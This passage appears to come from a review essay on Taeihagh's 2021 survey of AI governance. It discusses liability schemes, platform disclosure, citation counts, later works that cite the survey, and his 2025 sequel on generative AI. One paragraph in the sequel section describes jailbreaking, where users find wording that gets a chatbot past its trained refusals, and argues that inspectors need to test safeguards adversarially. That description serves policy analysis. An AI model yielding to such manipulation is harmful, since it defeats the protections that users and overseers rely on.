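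Where compensation depends on fault, the injured person has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Suppose a car with automatic steering drifts into a cyclist. The driver says she reasonably relied on the system, and the manufacturer says it told her to watch the road. If the cyclist can't prove that either was at fault, he may receive nothing.

Leiman compares the no-fault and hybrid schemes that already exist in Australia with a British law passed in 2018. Under a no-fault scheme, an injured person receives compensation without proving that anyone did wrong. The British law makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This means that the insurer, which can afford experts, handles the technical dispute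 over fault instead of the victim.

The British rule would not help this cyclist, however, because it applies only when the car does not need a human to monitor it. A no-fault scheme would cover him, but it does not by itself make a manufacturer pay for an unsafe design, so the government would need to give manufacturers another reason to improve their cars.

Di Porto and Zuppetta (2021), in *Co-regulating algorithmic disclosure for digital platforms*, focus on small and medium-sized businesses that depend on digital platforms, although Taeihagh's summary also emphasises consumers. They argue that the EU's light disclosure duties do too little about the platforms' advantages in information and bargaining power. For example, a small hotel may find most of its guests through a booking site. If an algorithm moves the hotel from the first page of results to the fifth, the owner cannot work out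 why from a general notice that price and reviews affect the ranking. Even if she finds out, she may have no other way to reach customers.

Di Porto and Zuppetta suggest that an algorithm should produce the disclosures too. The regulator and the affected groups would test it in advance, and enforcement would not depend on fines alone. Taeihagh adds that each disclosure would be tailored to its recipient, so the hotel's owner might learn that recent reviews had moved her hotel off the first page. Such a disclosure resembles the explanation that the EU Court of Justice later required in the Austrian credit-scoring case, but the regulator would check the method before anyone complained. Advance testing would also make it harder for a platform to publish misleading information. The owner's weak bargaining position would be harder to fix, because understanding the ranking does not give her another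 booking site to use.

### How the papers compare with the survey

Taeihagh's survey treats autonomous weapons and job loss as major risks, but none of the seven papers is devoted to either. Two papers are about care robots, and Taeihagh co-wrote one of them. The selection therefore probably reflects the contributors' interests more than how serious each risk is.

Job loss comes up in the care interviews, but they are a poor test of the survey's forecast that machines would take over routine cognitive work, because much care work is not of that kind. A study of bank clerks or insurance administrators would have tested the forecast more directly.

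The choice of documents helps explain why weapons receive so little attention. Only China, France and the United States mentioned military interests in the strategies that Radu analysed. Ulnicane and colleagues left out documents about AI in a single sector, which would exclude a strategy for military AI. Researchers studying how governments plan to control autonomous weapons would need to look at defence policies and the United Nations negotiations instead.

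None of the seven papers is mainly about discrimination either, although it is prominent in the survey. Ulnicane and colleagues discuss it mainly as a reason to involve more diverse groups in AI development, and Gahnberg mentions efforts to build more representative training data. Neither paper examines the tension between equity and efficiency.

The survey also calls for research on how governance frameworks work in practice. The strategy papers describe governments' promises, and the 60 care interviews describe professionals' hopes and fears. Neither could show whether regulation reduced harm, partly because there was so little regulation to study.

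## 2021 to 2026: how the article has been cited, used and followed up

### Citation counts

In June 2026 CitEc, the citation index of the economics database RePEc, listed 38 citations of Taeihagh's article, the most for any of the 157 *Policy and Society* papers from 2021 to 2025 in the index. Radu's paper on national strategies had 21, and the study of policy documents by Ulnicane and colleagues had 14. The two papers on care robots, Leiman's on liability, and Di Porto and Zuppetta's on disclosure had three each. Gahnberg's paper was not among the journal's 50 most cited.

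Twenty-six of the article's 38 citations came in the latest two years, compared with 8 of Radu's 21. Radu's article covers strategies published between 2017 and 2019, so it probably dates faster than a general survey.

Exaly's *Citation Report* listed 83 citations of the article by May 2024, more than twice CitEc's later figure. CitEc counts only citations from documents in RePEc, so it misses much of the work in law, computer science and health. The undercount probably affects the care-robot papers most, since nursing and robotics journals are the most likely to cite them. The cover page of an early copy of Taeihagh's article showed 2,064 views but only 2 citing articles, because few scholars had yet had time to write and publish a response.

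Citation totals also depend on what is counted. Rankless' profile *Araz Taeihagh*, which uses the open database OpenAlex, lists about 3,600 citations for all his work, but only 2,200 from papers that have themselves been cited. Google Scholar covers more publications than Scopus or Web of Science (Schneider, Kuss and colleagues, 2024, *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*), so its counts tend to be higher. Comparing papers within one index is therefore safer than comparing totals from different ones.

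### What later authors use it for

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a research programme on AI rules that reach beyond a single country. It cites Taeihagh's article as an earlier call for research on AI governance, and again as an overview of scholarship on national regulation. The first description fits well, but the second fits less well because Taeihagh mostly explains why governments in general struggle with AI. A reader who wants to compare countries would learn more from Radu.

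Tallberg and colleagues think researchers have concentrated too much on the national level. They cite a Council of Europe inventory of AI governance initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, which lists 166 from international organisations and 154 from national authorities. The inventory counts a treaty the same as a list of principles, so the totals are a poor measure of who has more influence, but they show that a survey centred on national governments leaves out a lot of activity.

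Also in 2023, the information systems researcher Fiona Nah and colleagues used obstacles Taeihagh had identified to explain why generative AI is hard to govern. Their passage covers opaque and unpredictable systems, fragmented data and regulators' lack of information, all of which appear in the 2021 article. They offer no new evidence in the passage that these obstacles apply to chatbots, although the argument applies to them fairly easily. PromptRiskDB's *Governance*, an entry in an online risk database, reproduces the passage.

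They also change one of his points. Taeihagh wrote that lawmakers may leave programmers' duties vague on purpose, to let companies experiment. In the restatement, lawmakers lack the information to write specific duties. Training regulators would help with a lack of information, but not with deliberate vagueness, which is a political choice.

PromptRiskDB lists the passage under "Governance failure". The entry's numbering and its codes for entity, intent and timing match those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks taken from published papers, so the entry probably came from there. It lists no mitigations because PromptRiskDB connects mitigations to risks through attack methods, and no attack method is linked to this risk. The entry includes the obstacles Taeihagh describes but doesn't mention that he also reviewed remedies.

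In October 2021, the AI policy researcher Angshuman Kaushik summarised Taeihagh's article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and wrote that it offers governments "a very feasible and pragmatic path". This is generous, since Kaushik had just reported Taeihagh's complaint that the frameworks gave too little detail on implementation.

### A literature review and a second introduction

Later research supports that complaint. For a 2023 systematic review, *AI governance*, Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues searched three databases and found 1,071 articles. After screening these and following citations to further papers, they kept 68, of which 61 were conceptual and only three were empirical. They named the limited understanding of how organisations implement AI governance as one of the field's main gaps.

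Their review does not include Taeihagh's article. They focused on the rules organisations set for their own AI systems, whereas he writes mainly about governments. But they did include the paper by Ulnicane and colleagues, which comes from the same special issue and also concerns public policy. The search dates do not fully explain the omission either, since they searched in March 2021, before his article came out, and again in January 2022.

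In November 2022, seventeen months after Taeihagh's introduction, Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues introduced a special issue on the same subject in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. In *Governing AI* (2022), they share his doubts about explainable AI but suggest that governments might do better to govern the uses and abuses of AI than the technology itself, which changes quickly and is hard to predict.

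One advantage of such a law is that it depends less on a definition of AI. Büthe and colleagues report that committees of the European Parliament disagreed, sometimes widely, about what the term covers. A rule against discriminatory lending could apply to any lender, whether applicants are scored by a neural network, a simple formula or a clerk. The approach is weaker for general-purpose models, which did not fit the largely use-based categories first proposed for the AI Act.

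The two introductions also differ on employment. Taeihagh expected engineering and scientific work to be relatively safe from automation. Büthe and colleagues gave a warning which has so far proved more accurate, that AI could already do many tasks of highly trained people, such as examining X-rays, and increasingly did them better.

Their special issue also contains an objection to adaptive governance. Büthe and colleagues would ideally like rules and applications to inform each other as they develop. However, they quote two contributors, Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman, who consider this unfeasible because governments have only "a narrow window" in which to act. The window is narrow because early choices make later changes expensive, an effect known as path dependence. For example, if hospitals build their records, training and contracts around one company's system, a regulator who finds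 a fault five years later may hesitate to order its removal.

Reuel and Undheim recommend binding minimum standards, which would reduce this problem if governments set them early. Even then, companies that have invested heavily under the first version of a rule will have a strong reason to oppose a second version.

### The 2025 article on generative AI

Taeihagh's *Governance of Generative AI* (2025) introduced another special issue of *Policy and Society*, which builds on the one from 2021. In it, he went beyond the narrow AI of the earlier article to discuss generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code. He kept many of his earlier concerns, including opacity, loss of control, privacy, bias and the power of large technology companies.

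*A framework for governance of Generative AI* (2025), a summary for public managers by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, contrasts generative AI with earlier systems, many of which followed rules and performed predefined tasks. This exaggerates the difference between the 2021 article and the one being summarised, because the 2021 article was already about machine learning rather than hand-written rules.

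Some of the risks are new, though. One is hallucination, in which a model produces false or invented content, often in convincing language. Unlike the corner cases of 2021, hallucinations also occur in ordinary situations. A chatbot can invent a court judgment in reply to a routine legal question, so a developer can't prevent the problem just by testing unusual questions.

Jailbreaking, which means manipulating a model into giving an answer that its safeguards should block, exposes a weakness in governance by design. Code that blurs every face in a robot's recordings works whatever anyone says to the robot, but a chatbot's refusals depend largely on its training, and a user may find wording that gets around them. An inspector would therefore have to try to defeat the safeguard as well as check that it exists.

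"Governance of Artificial Intelligence" treats intellectual property mainly as a protection for developers, who can use it to keep their algorithms secret. The 2025 sequel also treats it as a problem for them, because they collected writing and images from the internet without the owners' permission. A regulator may now have to protect a company's secrets while helping authors find out whether the company used their work.

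Taeihagh also added misinformation, fraud and the leakage of sensitive information. The person who causes harm through misinformation or fraud may be a user whom neither the developer nor the seller has met. For example, a criminal might use a voice generator to impersonate someone's daughter and ask for money. Making the developer liable could encourage better safeguards, but it would not catch the criminal. The same tool might also help a patient who has lost her voice.

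The sequel also covers the effects of automation on the creative industries, ANZSOG reports. This is a marked change from his 2021 forecast.

He recommends that governments become more adaptive, build expertise in the public sector, involve more people in decisions and act earlier. Regulatory sandboxes and pilot programmes would let officials see practical problems and revise the rules. These proposals mostly extend the 2021 article. The case for public expertise is probably the strongest, because every other measure depends on officials who understand the systems.

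Sandboxes are harder to use for a general-purpose model than for a care robot. A trial of the robot can reproduce much of what it will do in a nursing home, but a three-month trial of a chatbot in a tax office would reveal little about how teenagers use the same model for advice. A sandbox would therefore work better for a particular application, such as answering questions about tax returns, than for the whole model. Taeihagh also co-wrote a 2025 paper, listed by Rankless, on matching the design of sandboxes to their objectives.

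### The charge of a "governance fix"

Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* (2024), in the same issue, is more critical of governments' responses. She examined three early international efforts on generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the UK's AI Safety Summit. She found many overlapping centres of decision-making, but a few developed countries dominated them.

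Ulnicane coined the term "governance fix" for the initiatives' narrow, technocratic approach, which mostly treated generative AI as a set of risks to manage. The initiatives largely neglected what the technology should be for and gave the public a limited role, even though huge numbers of people were using it. She wants governments to counter the power of the large technology companies by enabling wide public participation.

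For example, an official managing the risks of a chatbot in schools would ask how often it makes mistakes and whether it protects pupils' data. Even if the chatbot passed every safety test, Ulnicane would have teachers, parents and pupils discuss whether the school needs it and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

Her evidence comes from international initiatives, so it applies less to national or EU law. Elected members of the European Parliament negotiated the AI Act, for instance, and some of its rules ban certain uses instead of managing their risks. Her remedy is also difficult, as she and her co-authors acknowledged in 2021. Büthe and colleagues cite more recent research suggesting that meaningful participation is hard to sustain on complex, fast-changing subjects, even with some public funding.

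Her criticism applies only partly to Taeihagh. He organises much of the sequel around risks and challenges, the framing she objects to, but he counts limited public engagement among the challenges and recommends participatory governance. He had already called for public debate in 2021.

### AI as a complex adaptive system

In *Responsible governance of generative AI*, Janssen (2025) cites Taeihagh's article in support of oversight, risk assessment and a balance between benefits and risks, and applies these ideas inside organisations. He mainly argues that generative AI belongs to a complex adaptive system, in which people, software, data and rules keep influencing one another, and the overall result is hard to predict from any single part.

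In one of Janssen's examples, officials use a model to draft a policy report that contains an invented fact. Another model later uses the report as a source, and the error spreads. Each official may have acted reasonably on the information available. An organisation that checks each project separately could miss the problem, so Janssen wants organisations to track which documents came from AI and to apply governance to the organisation as a whole.

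He argues that no single body can control such a system, and that governance should guide behaviour through fairly simple principles, such as evaluating a system's effect on society before releasing it. He also lists dozens of possible mechanisms, from ethics committees and complaint procedures to automated alerts, and advises organisations to combine those that suit their circumstances. He does not rank the mechanisms by how well they perform, so managers still have much of the difficult work to do.

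Janssen proposes joint accountability to address unclear responsibility. The developer, the supplier and the organisation using the AI would accept that they are accountable to one another for making it work properly and for its consequences. They would share information and analyse risks together. This could help when a hospital, a contractor and a manufacturer each hold part of the evidence about a faulty care robot.

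But being accountable to one another is different from being accountable to the injured patient. If the three organisations share responsibility without deciding who pays, she may still have to pursue each of them. Joint accountability would work better if a law let her claim the full amount from any one of them and left them to divide the cost afterwards.

Janssen also overstates how little control developers have over these systems. He writes that generative AI learns from people's use of it, and that developers cannot be held accountable for autonomously learning machines because they lack control. In most commercial chatbots, however, the underlying model stays fixed until the developer updates it, and the developer chooses which user data to train on. The model's outputs remain hard to predict, but the developer decides when to release or withdraw it.

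### Governance inside companies

Schneider and colleagues, whose 2026 revision covers literature up to the start of that year, place Taeihagh's sequel among work aimed at policymakers and society. They argue that such work does not address how a whole company should govern generative AI. An employee can start using a public chatbot without asking anyone, and can even build a small application and share it worldwide, so a manager who approves only official projects would miss these uses.

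This is more a gap in coverage than an error, since Taeihagh was writing for governments. But it matters for his recommendations, because a ministry could run a careful sandbox for one approved system while its staff paste confidential documents into another. Schneider and colleagues recommend training, monitoring and, in the revised version, adaptive governance within the company, to keep up with changes in both technology and regulation.

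None of these authors disputes a specific claim in the 2021 article, not even its inaccurate account of the Tesla crashes. Tallberg and colleagues, Nah and colleagues, and Janssen cite it for general points that few would contest. Their citations show that scholars find the survey useful, but are weak evidence that anyone has checked its details.
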